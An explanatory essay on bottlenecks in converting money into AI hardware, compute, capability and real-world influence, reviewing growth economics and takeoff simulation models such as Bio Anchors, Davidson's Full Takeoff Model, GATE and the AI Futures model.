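# Bottlenecks on the path from money to AI hardware, compute, capability and real-world influence

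## The steps from money to influence, and what a bottleneck is

Forecasters often treat progress in artificial intelligence (AI) as a series of conversions. A company spends money on hardware, the hardware performs computation, the computation is used to build and run models, and people use those models to affect the world. Some of the proceeds then pay for more hardware. On this view, the pace of AI progress depends on how much is lost in each conversion and how long each one takes.

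No standard work covers the whole sequence, so readers have to piece it together from economics, chip analysis, machine-learning research and studies of how firms adopt new technology. The closest is probably *GATE* (2025), a simulation model from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. The model goes from investment to computing power, then to automated work and economic output, and back to investment.

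### Four conversions and a return path

One step on the path from money to influence is converting money into hardware. For example, a company might raise $30 million to sell dental surgeries a telephone assistant that books and moves appointments. An NVIDIA H100, the processor that *GATE* uses as its benchmark, costs roughly $30,000, so the money would buy about a thousand chips. In practice it would buy fewer, because the company must also pay for power, cooling and fast connections between the chips.

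Next, the hardware has to yield usable compute, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. One H100 can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, but it sits idle while it waits for data or while a technician repairs a neighbouring chip. A chip's utilisation is the share of its theoretical operations that does useful work. At 40 per cent utilisation, a thousand chips do as much useful work as four hundred would at full utilisation.

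The company then has to turn compute into capability. Training, the long computation that sets a model's internal numbers, produces a model that can understand a caller who wants "Thursday, but not before the school run". Training is a fixed cost, since the company can copy the finished model as often as it likes. Each telephone call then uses more compute, called inference compute.

The last conversion is from capability into influence, and it needs an actuator, which is whatever carries a system's output into the world. The assistant's actuator is an account with permission to write in the surgery's diary. A dentist who distrusts the assistant and only lets it take messages gets much less out of the same model. Surgeries that use the assistant pay a monthly fee, and the company spends part of that fee on chips, so the steps begin again.

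Sarah Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, describes her company this way in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. She reports that OpenAI's compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. She believes that more compute would have brought in customers faster. That may be true, but three years of figures from one company cannot rule out the reverse explanation, that sales and private capital paid for the compute. Gigawatts measure electricity, so the figures also leave out any gains in computation per watt.

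Better AI can feed back into its own development by making compute cheaper as well as by bringing in money. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describe one loop in which better AI automates more tasks and so attracts investment, and another in which the automated tasks include hardware research, so compute gets cheaper. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) reports a small, similar example in software. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol helped engineers rewrite the software that serves OpenAI's models to customers, and the work cut serving costs by 20 per cent. That gain could carry into the next round of the loop without depending on payments from customers.

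### Effective compute as a product

The first two conversions and part of the third fit into one multiplication:

effective compute = money spent × operations per dollar × share of operations put to use × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If a new training method halves the compute needed, algorithmic efficiency doubles. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Tom Davidson's simulation of AI progress for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, is also based on effective compute. Davidson gives the example that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. In *GATE*, a unit of effective compute costs 1/(H·S) dollars, where H is the number of operations a year that a dollar of hardware provides (about 10¹⁸ for an H100) and S is algorithmic efficiency.

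Suppose that within a year the company doubles its spending, hardware improves to 1.3 times as many operations per dollar, algorithms become three times as efficient, and utilisation stays the same. Effective compute grows 2 × 1.3 × 3 = 7.8 times. Now suppose that rivals are buying too, and scarcity pushes up prices until double the money buys only 1.5 times as many chips. Effective compute then grows 1.5 × 1.3 × 3 = 5.85 times. The technology has improved just as much, but the company ends up with a quarter less effective compute because some of its extra spending went to chip sellers through higher prices.

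The input of 1.3 matches the finding in the title of Rahman (2024), *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*. A newer estimate by Epoch AI, which averages over the chips that customers bought in each quarter, is about 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 36 to 66. That would raise the first product from 7.8 to 8.9. The threefold gain in algorithms is high compared with older studies. Those that *GATE* cites find that the compute needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months, which is a factor of 1.7 to 2.5 a year. With those values, the first product is between 4.4 and 6.6.

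Better software improves every chip a company already owns, while better hardware only improves the chips it has yet to buy. Suppose a company starts with 100 units of compute and spends enough to buy another 100 at last year's price-performance. If price-performance has since improved by 30 per cent, it gets 130. It also loses about 30 of the old units, since *GATE* puts the depreciation of computing hardware at around 30 per cent a year. That leaves about 200 units. A threefold gain in algorithms applies to all of them, so effective compute ends at about 600, six times where it began. The multiplication describes what a year's money buys, and the company's total stock of compute follows with a lag.

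We also can't measure the factors from prices alone. *The Price of Progress* (2025) compiles a large dataset of the cost of running benchmarks and finds that the price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year for frontier models. It attributes this fall to economic forces as well as to hardware and algorithms. A seller who accepts a thinner margin, for example, lowers the price without making computation more efficient.

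The formula is bookkeeping and a poor guide to bottlenecks. Because its factors multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the result, however small the others are. A bottleneck must therefore lie within one of the factors (operations per dollar, for example, depends on factories, memory and electricity) or further along the chain. The formula also leaves out data, an omission that *GATE* lists among its own limitations.

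### Complements, substitutes and bottlenecks

A bottleneck is an input so scarce that adding more of the others barely raises output until it grows too. To say how much "barely" is, economists use a production function with constant elasticity of substitution. For two equally weighted inputs X₁ and X₂ it reads

Y = (½·X₁^ρ + ½·X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is output and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Below one the inputs are complements, like dentists and dental chairs. Above one they are substitutes, like two brands of chip. (At exactly one the formula turns into the square root of X₁ × X₂.)

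Start with both inputs at 1, so that output is 1, and raise only the first.

| First input multiplied by | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 31.6 | 266 |

When σ is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in the first input multiplies output by 1.98, and no increase in that input alone can double it. When σ is 2, the same increase multiplies output by 30.25. If σ is 0.5 and the first input has already risen to 100, doubling it again raises output only from 1.98 to 1.99, while doubling the other input raises it to 3.92.

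This elasticity is different from the simpler elasticity of output with respect to an input, which is the percentage change in output when that input alone rises by one per cent. At the starting point, the simpler elasticity is 0.5 for both inputs in every column of the table. Small changes therefore look the same whether the inputs are complements or substitutes, and someone who saw only those changes could easily extrapolate the early response into a range where it no longer holds. The columns differ much only when one input grows far more than the other, as many forecasts expect compute to do.

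The elasticity of substitution can also change. Training and inference compute can replace each other only within a limited range. *GATE* estimates that one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute can replace about one order of magnitude of training compute. Beyond a few orders of magnitude, more inference no longer makes up for less training, and a task too hard for the trained model stays too hard however long the model runs.

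In the dental example, the complement is the dentists' time. If their diaries are already full, an assistant that can take a hundred times as many calls does not increase the number of patients they treat. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply the same kind of function to the whole economy, with one sector for intelligence and another for physical work. They separate the two because AI grows at the speed of computing, while physical capital and labour do not. This is closely related to the weak-link argument in growth economics, where the tasks that improve slowest determine total output.

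### Steps that cannot overlap

The time a step takes can also limit progress. Suppose a project takes ten days, eight for analysis and two for a laboratory test that can't start until the analysis is done. If AI makes the analysis instantaneous, the project still takes two days, so speeding up that 80 per cent of the work can make the whole project at most five times faster.

The general rule, known in computer engineering as Amdahl's law, gives the overall speed-up as 1/((1 − p) + p/s), where p is the share of the original time that gets faster and s is how much faster it gets. If p is 0.8, making that part 10 times as fast makes the whole 3.6 times as fast, and making it 100 times as fast makes the whole 4.8 times as fast. Most of the possible gain comes early, so speeding up the same part further adds little.

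*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives an example of how weak a feedback loop can be for this reason. If Google makes web search 10 per cent faster, its own staff, who spend perhaps 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching, save about 0.05 per cent of their time. The next improvement at Google then arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. The guide also reports the writer Kevin Kelly's objection to forecasts of very rapid AI progress, which is that faster thought will soon be held up by slower processes.

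The strength of this objection depends on whether the slow share stays fixed. We assumed it does in the ten-day project, but in a real one the staff might start several tests at once, or find that a simulation can replace half of them, and either would raise the ceiling. The calculated ceiling applies only to one way of organising the work, and people reorganise work when the reward is large.

### A hard limit, a rising price and a delay

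People use "bottleneck" for obstacles that money affects in different ways. Money can overcome some of them, but the price rises the faster a buyer wants to go. Others mostly take time, and a few would stop any buyer, no matter how much they spend. *GATE* has equations for the rising price and for the hard limit, and treats the time it takes to build factories as one reason the price rises so steeply.

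*GATE* models the rising price with an adjustment cost, a surcharge on growing quickly. The strength of the surcharge depends on an exponent, which the paper sets above 2 for computing hardware. If the exponent is 3 and the other free parameter is 1 (values chosen here only to show the shape of the curve), a buyer who adds 10 per cent to their stock of compute pays about 10 per cent more than the base price, and one who doubles it pays 2.3 times the base price.

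The delay comes from construction. *GATE* cites figures of 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of building a semiconductor factory to production. A lead time like this matters most when demand grows fast. Friar says OpenAI's compute has tripled every year. If a company grows at that rate and its suppliers need two years, it has to order nine times its present capacity now, before it knows whether it will have enough customers. Friar writes of commitments made years in advance, and admits that capacity sometimes exceeds usage and sometimes falls short of it.

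*GATE* sets a hard limit on usable compute because computing produces heat, and the planet can only shed so much. The limit is 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, roughly the yearly output of almost seven quadrillion H100s. It assumes the most efficient conventional chips physics seems to allow, running on 1 per cent of the solar energy that reaches Earth annually. This limit is too remote to matter in the next few years. *GATE* also places ceilings on hardware and software efficiency, which affect growth earlier. The growth from a given research effort shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance to the ceiling, measured on a logarithmic scale. Halfway there, the same effort yields half the growth it otherwise would.

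The same obstacle can be a hard limit or a temporary delay, depending on the time period. Over six months, a shortage of chip factories is effectively a hard limit, and buyers who bid against each other only change who gets the existing chips. Within five years, the shortage has ended and was only a delay. A claim that some input "will stop" AI progress is hard to assess unless it includes a date and a price.

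### Good, Bostrom and Hoffman

The idea that AI could help build better and cheaper AI predates modern AI chips. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one equal to a baby at many times the expense, and then, for a small percentage more, a baby Newton. They would then explain to the machine how it was built and set it to work on a bigger and much more economical successor. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. An editor's note at the end of the essay contains an early form of the bottleneck objection, that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them.

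The better-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966). A machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

Bostrom expressed the idea as a ratio, in which the rate of change in intelligence equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. After what Bostrom calls the crossover, most of the effort comes from the system itself. If recalcitrance then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, but if it rises in step with intelligence, growth is linear. He classed hardware as potentially low in recalcitrance because a project might be able to buy more, though a commenter on *Superintelligence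 6* objected that a project would probably have bought any cheap and useful hardware before reaching human level. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, stresses that Bostrom offered his equations "for illustration only". Recalcitrance combines every obstacle into one number, so the ratio doesn't show whether progress is held up by an expensive chip or an unsolved research problem.

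Ben Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* treats software and hardware separately. An AI project improves its software S by its own work, but must buy its hardware H with money it earns. Its intelligence is I = S^α·H^β, where α and β are the elasticities of intelligence with respect to software and hardware. At each moment the project puts a share A of its effort into software and the rest into earning money. The return on each activity is proportional to the effort put into it and to the project's current intelligence.

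The share that makes intelligence grow fastest is A = α/(α + β). If software and hardware matter equally, the project spends half its effort on each, regardless of the price of hardware. Using a linear approximation, Hoffman finds that the rule still holds when wages rise steadily and hardware costs fall steadily. But a project that can borrow enough to cover hardware's share stops earning money and puts all of its own effort into software.

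Growth then depends on the sum α + β. If the sum equals one, intelligence grows exponentially. If it is less than one, growth is polynomial. For instance, with a sum of two thirds, intelligence rises with the square of time. If the sum is greater than one, the equations give infinite intelligence at a finite date, though in reality some assumption fails to hold before then.

The formula S^α·H^β assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly one, which might be wrong. Under that assumption, enough hardware can always make up for poor software, and vice versa. If hardware and software were instead equally weighted complements with an elasticity of 0.5, a project that bought a hundred times the hardware and kept its old algorithms would end up not quite twice as intelligent. In Hoffman's model, hardware also arrives at once, and the project's own orders never raise its price. *Takeoff Speeds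 and Discontinuities*, part of a project that maps disagreements about AI risk, states that a software-driven explosion happens only if further improvement is limited by intelligence rather than by physical processes that nobody can speed up.

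## Simulation models that follow spending through to automation

A reader can solve Hoffman's equations with pen and paper because only software and hardware change in his model. Models in which prices, research budgets and the whole economy also respond to AI need a computer to recalculate everything at short intervals. Most of these models follow the loop from the previous section, from spending to effective compute to automated tasks and back to spending. They differ mainly in which steps AI can speed up.

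### Bio Anchors

These models built on Bio Anchors (2020), a report by Ajeya Cotra for Open Philanthropy. Tom Davidson, who later extended it, explains its main idea in the post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. Cotra estimated how many FLOP it would take to train highly capable AI with 2020 algorithms. Because nobody knows this number, she spread probability over a wide range, guided by biological comparisons such as the computation involved in evolution, and left some probability that no amount would be enough. In the model, algorithmic progress lowers the requirement at a steady rate, while the compute developers can afford rises as hardware improves and they spend more. The forecast date is when they can afford the required compute.

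*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) uses a median training requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP, about 300 billion times the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of a past training run it mentions. In Bio Anchors, algorithms and hardware each double in efficiency every 2.5 years, so together they cut the gap to a quarter over that period. With a constant budget, closing the gap would take about 48 years. Each tenfold increase in the budget saves about four years, but Bio Anchors has spending grow by only 3 per cent a year once a training run costs around $200 billion.

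In Bio Anchors, nothing AI does before the forecast date changes that date. Hardware in the model would keep improving at the same pace even if AI did half the work of designing chips.

### The Full Takeoff Model

In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, AI can contribute before it can do everything. The model estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. A task is readily automatable if automating it would be profitable and an organisation could do so within a year by making it a priority, whether or not any organisation does.

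Davidson's best guess is that training AI that can perform all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can perform a fifth of them, though he finds anything from tenfold to 100-million-fold plausible.

The evidence for this number is thin. OpenAI used about 300 times as much compute to train GPT-3 as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more jumps of that size would cross the gap, making it nearly 100,000-fold. Comparisons of brain size and IQ point to about a hundredfold, but they rely on an extrapolation he admits is heroic. These comparisons also treat intelligence as a single scale. AI might do a fifth of all tasks through speed and memory while remaining poor at the rest, which would widen the gap.

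If the requirement for full automation is held fixed, a wider gap brings full automation sooner, because AI that can do a fifth of tasks arrives earlier and has more time to help with the remaining research.

At each step, the simulation calculates the effective compute in the largest training run and converts it into the share of tasks that AI can automate. In the best-guess version, AI can automate 20 per cent of tasks at 10³² FLOP (at 2020 efficiency) and all of them at 10³⁶. AI takes over those tasks in the economy and in research, so GDP rises and both chips and algorithms improve faster, which makes the next training run larger.

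Davidson assumes that the world "wakes up" when AI can readily automate about 6 per cent of tasks, rather than modelling why people invest. After that, worldwide spending on AI compute doubles every three years. The share of the world's chips used for the largest training run also roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap. This increase in share can cover a narrow gap almost by itself, but it can't be repeated because the share can't exceed 100 per cent.

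Davidson's model treats hardware and software research separately. From past data, he estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research yields roughly five doublings in operations per dollar. For software, the figure is about 1.25 doublings. Hardware therefore looks like the better investment, but cumulative spending responds slowly to new money. If growth in annual hardware research spending jumps from 5 to 17 per cent, growth in the cumulative total takes about eight years to pass 10 per cent.

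Thinking also can't replace the physical equipment that hardware research needs, or the experimental compute (compute for testing ideas) that software research needs. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI workers with no additional equipment could speed up hardware research about a hundredfold but raise GDP only about sixfold.

### The bottleneck parameter

Tasks that AI can't yet do also limit the gains from automating the others. Davidson sets ρ to −0.5 in the production function from the previous section, which gives an elasticity of substitution of two thirds and makes tasks complements.

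Suppose AI automates a share x of tasks and people move to the rest. If AI produces only as much on each automated task as people then produce on each remaining one, total output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − x). If AI's output on its tasks is unlimited, total output rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ). The exponent is 3 when ρ is −0.5.

| Share of tasks automated | AI only keeps pace | Unlimited AI |
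|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Even unlimited AI can't double output when 20 per cent of tasks are automated, but the ceiling is much higher at 75 per cent because everyone then works on the remaining quarter. This assumes that people change jobs immediately and are equally good at the new work. A chip designer whose task is automated might need years to become useful in a laboratory, and Davidson lists the omission of this delay among the model's limitations.

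### Where the median of three years comes from

Davidson's simple calculation gives eight years to cross the 10,000-fold gap with human investment alone. Adding more detailed bottlenecks raises this to about twelve years. Letting AI help with research and economic growth then cuts it to about five years.

The median of three years comes from running the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. A 10,000-fold gap gives five years, but Davidson redraws any combination of inputs that implies AI could already readily automate more than 1 per cent of the economy or 5 per cent of AI research. This lowers the median gap to about 2,000-fold and the time to about four years. In some runs, AI research is also easier to automate than other work, which lowers the median time by another year, to three. The middle 80 per cent of runs give times between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

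According to Davidson, the training requirement affects the result most, followed by the size of the gap and then the penalty for adding researchers in parallel. The penalty reflects the fact that ten people rarely make progress ten times as fast as one. It is hard to estimate for AI workers, who could number in the millions. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* states that models of very rapid AI progress lack a parameter for these workers' ability to divide, coordinate and recombine their work.

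### Inputs that events have overtaken

Spending has grown much faster than Davidson assumed. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, which is roughly fourfold growth each year. In Davidson's model, worldwide spending grows by about 26 per cent a year after the wake-up. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a single company can also grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which the model allows for too. But Epoch AI also finds that the AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP, so the growth does not come only from one company outbidding others.

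The jump also seems to have come before AI reached the 6 per cent threshold. In his post, Davidson equates 6 per cent of cognitive tasks with about $3 trillion a year in added output. According to Friar, OpenAI's annualised revenue was only a little over $20 billion in 2025. AI might be able to do far more than that figure suggests, because revenue measures only what customers already pay for. But investors evidently didn't wait for the visible benefits to reach trillions of dollars.

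The 2.5-year doubling time for algorithms was slow even when Davidson chose it. Most of the measurements he cites put the doubling time at one to two years, but he kept the slower figure to be cautious. In his model, a faster doubling time would bring full automation forward by two to five years and shorten the crossing.

The fastest runs can also be ruled out, since in 1 per cent of the main set AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks by about September 2025. Most of these corrections to the inputs make the model's projections faster, but its two most important inputs, the gap and the training requirement, remain as uncertain as before.

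### GATE and the whole economy

Epoch AI's *GATE* uses Davidson's gap inside a model of the world economy. It converts dollars to effective compute, allowing for depreciation, physical ceilings and a surcharge on fast expansion, and then converts effective compute to automated tasks. Each tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same additional share of tasks, from a lower threshold up to the amount needed for full automation. If AI starts with 5 per cent of tasks and the gap is 10,000-fold, each tenfold increase adds almost 24 percentage points.

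How much of an automated task gets done also depends on the inference compute the model assigns to it, which determines how many "digital workers" are available. Output comes from their work combined with human labour, ordinary capital such as buildings, and resources in fixed supply, such as land. A single hypothetical planner divides this output between consumption, more chips, research and other capital to maximise the total value of consumption over time, with future consumption discounted.

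In the 2025 announcement of *GATE*, this planner invests more than 10 per cent of world GDP in compute, about fifty times the actual level at the time, and most of the investment comes before AI has produced much of value. With the default settings, AI development immediately takes 20 per cent of world output, which *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts at $25 trillion in the first year.

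The reason is that fully automated labour would be worth on the order of $50 trillion a year, which is about what workers worldwide earn. Ignoring discounting, spending $25 trillion would pay for itself if it brought full automation forward by roughly six months. In the model's basic form, the planner also knows in advance that automation will succeed.

The frictions delay this spending less than one might expect. A surcharge on fast growth is a reason to start early and spread purchases over more years. Depreciation is a reason to wait, since only about a third of a stock of chips is left after three years. But *GATE* adds training compute to a running total that never depreciates, so capability remains after the chips wear out. The ceilings on hardware and software efficiency have no effect at the start of a simulation, because the slowdown they cause is measured from that point.

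### What the authors and critics make of the result

Epoch AI calls the immediate 20 per cent investment unrealistic and advises against reading the outputs as precise forecasts. Potlogea and Ho tried to lower the figure. They reduced the returns to research, on the grounds that a company captures only part of the benefit of its discoveries, but this alone barely changed the initial investment. Adding a 50 per cent chance that automation can never go beyond 30 per cent of tasks lowered it only from 24 to about 15 per cent of world output.

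*GATE*'s growth forecasts are just as extreme. With the default settings, the world economy grows by 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Growth can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks, despite the bottleneck between tasks. The default ρ of −0.65 makes that bottleneck a little stricter than Davidson's, and in his formula it would lower the ceiling at 50 per cent automation from 8 times to about 5.8.

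Potlogea and Ho offer several explanations for the difference between the planner and real investors, including expected regulation, taxes on unusually high profits and the unknown cost of automating physical work. They admit they can't identify the main one. They think the result should make people somewhat more inclined to believe the world invests too little in AI.

That reading seems generous. Someone who was sure that enough compute would automate every task, and who could collect the benefits, might well spend a fifth of world output on it. Real investors aren't sure of this and can't collect the benefits, so their smaller budgets don't show that they have made a mistake. The result is better evidence about the model's assumptions than about how much the world should spend.

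The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, praises its treatment of hardware, software and physical limits, but doubts that ρ should stay constant, because AI might at first do routine work that makes experienced staff more productive and later supervise or replace them. He also points out that companies ignore both the harm AI might do, such as loss of control over weapons, and its wider benefits, so a market could invest too much as easily as too little.

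Another reviewer, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, thinks that *GATE* handles the reinvestment of AI earnings in new chip factories better than its predecessors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Not Feeling the AGI*, worries about the regulatory, legal and social frictions that the model ignores. According to Potlogea and Ho, some AI researchers make the opposite complaint, that software could improve itself rapidly without the expansion of chips and output that *GATE* requires. Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* still lists calibration against real-world data as work to be done.

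### Coding labour and experimental compute

The dispute about software is easier to examine in a model of AI research itself, such as the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*. The model estimates when AI will reach milestones including an "Automated Coder", which fully automates coding, and superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. It puts full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, in large part because it assumes that AI speeds up research less before that point.

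Research in this model starts with experiments. Their rate depends on coding labour L, from people and AI, and on experimental compute C:

X = (a·(C^0.65)^ρ + (1 − a)·(L^0.5)^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ ≈ −0.155

Here X is the rate of experiments and a is the weight on compute. The exponents below one represent diminishing returns. Having 100 times as many programmers raises effective labour only 10 times, because they duplicate work and wait for each other. The negative ρ makes labour and compute mild complements.

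The model then multiplies X by "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments worth running. Researchers at the top 0.1 per cent have 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher, and AI's taste improves with effective compute. The product is research effort, which drives algorithmic progress, though each gain is harder to find than the last.

At present levels, ten times the experimental compute multiplies research effort by about 2.5, while a hundred times the coding labour only about doubles it. The developers based the compute estimate on interviews and surveys, so it reflects informed opinion more than measurement. Coding labour alone can't multiply research effort by more than about 15, because researchers eventually have all the code they can use and need more chips to go further.

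### Halting compute growth in 2027 or 2029

In a forum comment, one of the model's developers reported how its forecast changes if compute for experiments and training stops growing. With the comment's parameter values, the Automated Coder normally arrives in 2030, but it arrives in 2039 if growth stops at the start of 2027 and in March 2031 if growth stops at the start of 2029. The two extra years of growth therefore cut the delay from about nine years to about one.

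Part of the explanation is that the normal run still has about three years to go at the start of 2027, but a little over one at the start of 2029. Developers also keep the chips they already have, since a halt only stops them from adding more. Experimental compute is growing about threefold a year, slowing to about twofold by 2030, so a halt in 2029 leaves them with four to nine times as much as a halt in 2027. By the estimate above, that supports roughly 1.7 to 2.4 times the research effort.

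A halt also takes time to have its full effect. Researchers start with as much compute as they would have had anyway, then fall further behind the normal run over the years while new ideas get harder to find. By the developer's rough calculation, about 70 per cent of the growth in research effort comes from experimental compute. Over the long period after a 2027 halt, algorithms improve at about half the normal speed on average. Training compute has also stopped growing, so capability improves at about a quarter of the normal speed.

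The 2029 halt matters more after the Automated Coder arrives. It lengthens the time from then to superintelligence from about 1.3 years to about four, because coding is plentiful by that point and compute limits research.

These results come from one set of parameter values in an unreleased version of the model. The difference between the two dates is more informative than the dates themselves, because it results from keeping the existing chips, which any such halt would allow.

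### Takeoff with a tenth of the compute

In a longer forum analysis, the group compared a halt in the growth of an AI company's compute with a more severe scenario, in which the company loses 90 per cent of the compute it uses for experiments, for automated researchers and for training its best models. The median result is that this loss would make progress about six times slower, with an 80 per cent interval from 3.5 to 8.

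The usual way of calculating effective compute doesn't work well here. The Full Takeoff Model and *GATE* multiply all the compute that has gone into training by the current efficiency of algorithms. If the cut reduces that total to a tenth, the modeled slowdown is too large, because the calculation makes the company's best model much worse even though the company still has it. If the total stays as it was, the slowdown is too small, because every new algorithm also counts as an improvement to computations the company did years ago.

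The analysis avoids both errors by applying each algorithm only to compute spent after its discovery. Right after the cut, capability grows at a tenth of its former rate. The rate then recovers, because better algorithms can make up for some of the missing compute. But a company with less compute needs better algorithms to reach the same capability, and these are harder to find.

Let r be the factor by which the cut reduces research effort, and let β measure how quickly further improvements get harder. The long-run slowdown N is

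N = (r × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β))

Progress slows by only a factor of r if improvements don't get harder at all (β = 0), and by a factor of ten if they get harder so quickly that algorithms can't make up for any of the lost compute. When coding labour is plentiful, a tenfold cut in compute reduces the rate of experiments by a factor of 10^0.65, or about 4.5. With that value of r and a β of 0.5, chosen here for illustration, progress slows by a factor of 5.9.

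The timing of the cut makes much less difference than the timing of the halt. With median parameter values, the slowdown ranges from 5.2 to about 6 depending on when the cut occurs. Most of the uncertainty comes from the current speed of algorithmic progress. The analysis also treats training as one continuous process, but companies sometimes have to train a new model from scratch. That would take far longer with a tenth of the chips, so the true slowdown may be somewhat larger.

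### Where the models stop

| Model | Where progress slows | What it leaves out | How it treats use in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | Training requirement and training budget | Help from AI before the forecast date | Ends when a developer can afford the training run |
| Full Takeoff Model | Tasks AI can't yet do, research equipment, experimental compute | Data, investors' incentives, sudden jumps in capability | Counts what organisations could readily automate, with no delay |
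| *GATE* | Cost of fast expansion, remaining human tasks, scarce resources, physical ceilings | Data, progress in other technologies, competition between companies | AI replaces workers without robots or regulatory delay |
| AI Futures model | Experimental compute, ideas that get harder to find | AI's help with hardware research | Ends at capability milestones |

None of the four models accounts for the time the last step, from capability to influence, would take. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expects AI to go from being able to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to 100 per cent in about three years. But he guesses, outside his model, that actual use would take about ten years to spread from 20 per cent of tasks to more than 95 per cent, assuming that AI does what people intend. New technologies usually take decades to affect economic growth noticeably,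 workers and organisations resist being replaced, and people would be cautious about handing over important decisions.

Slow adoption would also delay the money meant to pay for the next round of chips. In *GATE*, where higher output pays for further investment, this could slow the whole chain from investment to automation. Slow adoption would affect AI research less, because a company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for customers or regulators. Davidson therefore expects the use of AI in research to follow AI capabilities closely. If he is right and investors keep paying for compute, algorithms could improve quickly for years while most of the economy changes slowly.

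## Growth theory on feedback loops and tasks that resist speeding up

The simulations depend heavily on assumptions about how much the tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest, and how much each improvement helps to produce the next. Growth economists study both questions with smaller models. Some argue that the slowest essential tasks limit how fast everything else can go. Others argue that several kinds of research can speed each other up enough to overcome that limit.

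### Why growth follows the slowest essential task

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the weak-link argument to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a sceptical essay in The Gradient, quotes their view that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". But growth in their model can explode if AI takes over every task in producing both goods and ideas, as Jones and Tonetti explain in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026).

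Suppose a firm sells fitted kitchens, which need design and installation in equal measure. Software does the design, and its output grows by 30 per cent a year. Fitters do the installation and improve by 1 per cent a year. With an elasticity of substitution σ of 0.5, the firm's output grows like this:

| Year | Design | Installation | Total output | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
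| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 13.7% |
| 5 | 3.7 | 1.05 | 1.64 | 6.2% |
| 10 | 13.8 | 1.10 | 2.05 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 190 | 1.22 | 2.42 | 1.1% |

Total growth is roughly the average of the two tasks' growth rates, weighted by their shares of total cost. Design starts at half of the cost, but it gets so cheap that its share is less than 1 per cent after 20 years. By then its 30 per cent growth adds almost nothing to total growth.

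Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, sees the same pattern in the history of computing. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive. Income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through both electrification and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) adds that all those inventions may have been necessary just to keep growth at 2 per cent. If so, AI could matter a great deal without raising the growth rate.

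### Unlimited output on some of the tasks

Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, total output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2 per cent of US GDP, so with σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country about 2 per cent richer. Jones and Tonetti also consider cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. With their preferred σ of 0.3, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by slightly less than a fifth.

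In this calculation, displaced people stay idle. If they and their equipment could spread evenly over the remaining tasks, the exponent would rise by one, to 1/(1 − σ). Davidson's ceilings for the Full Takeoff Model assume this kind of reallocation, which is one reason they are so much higher.

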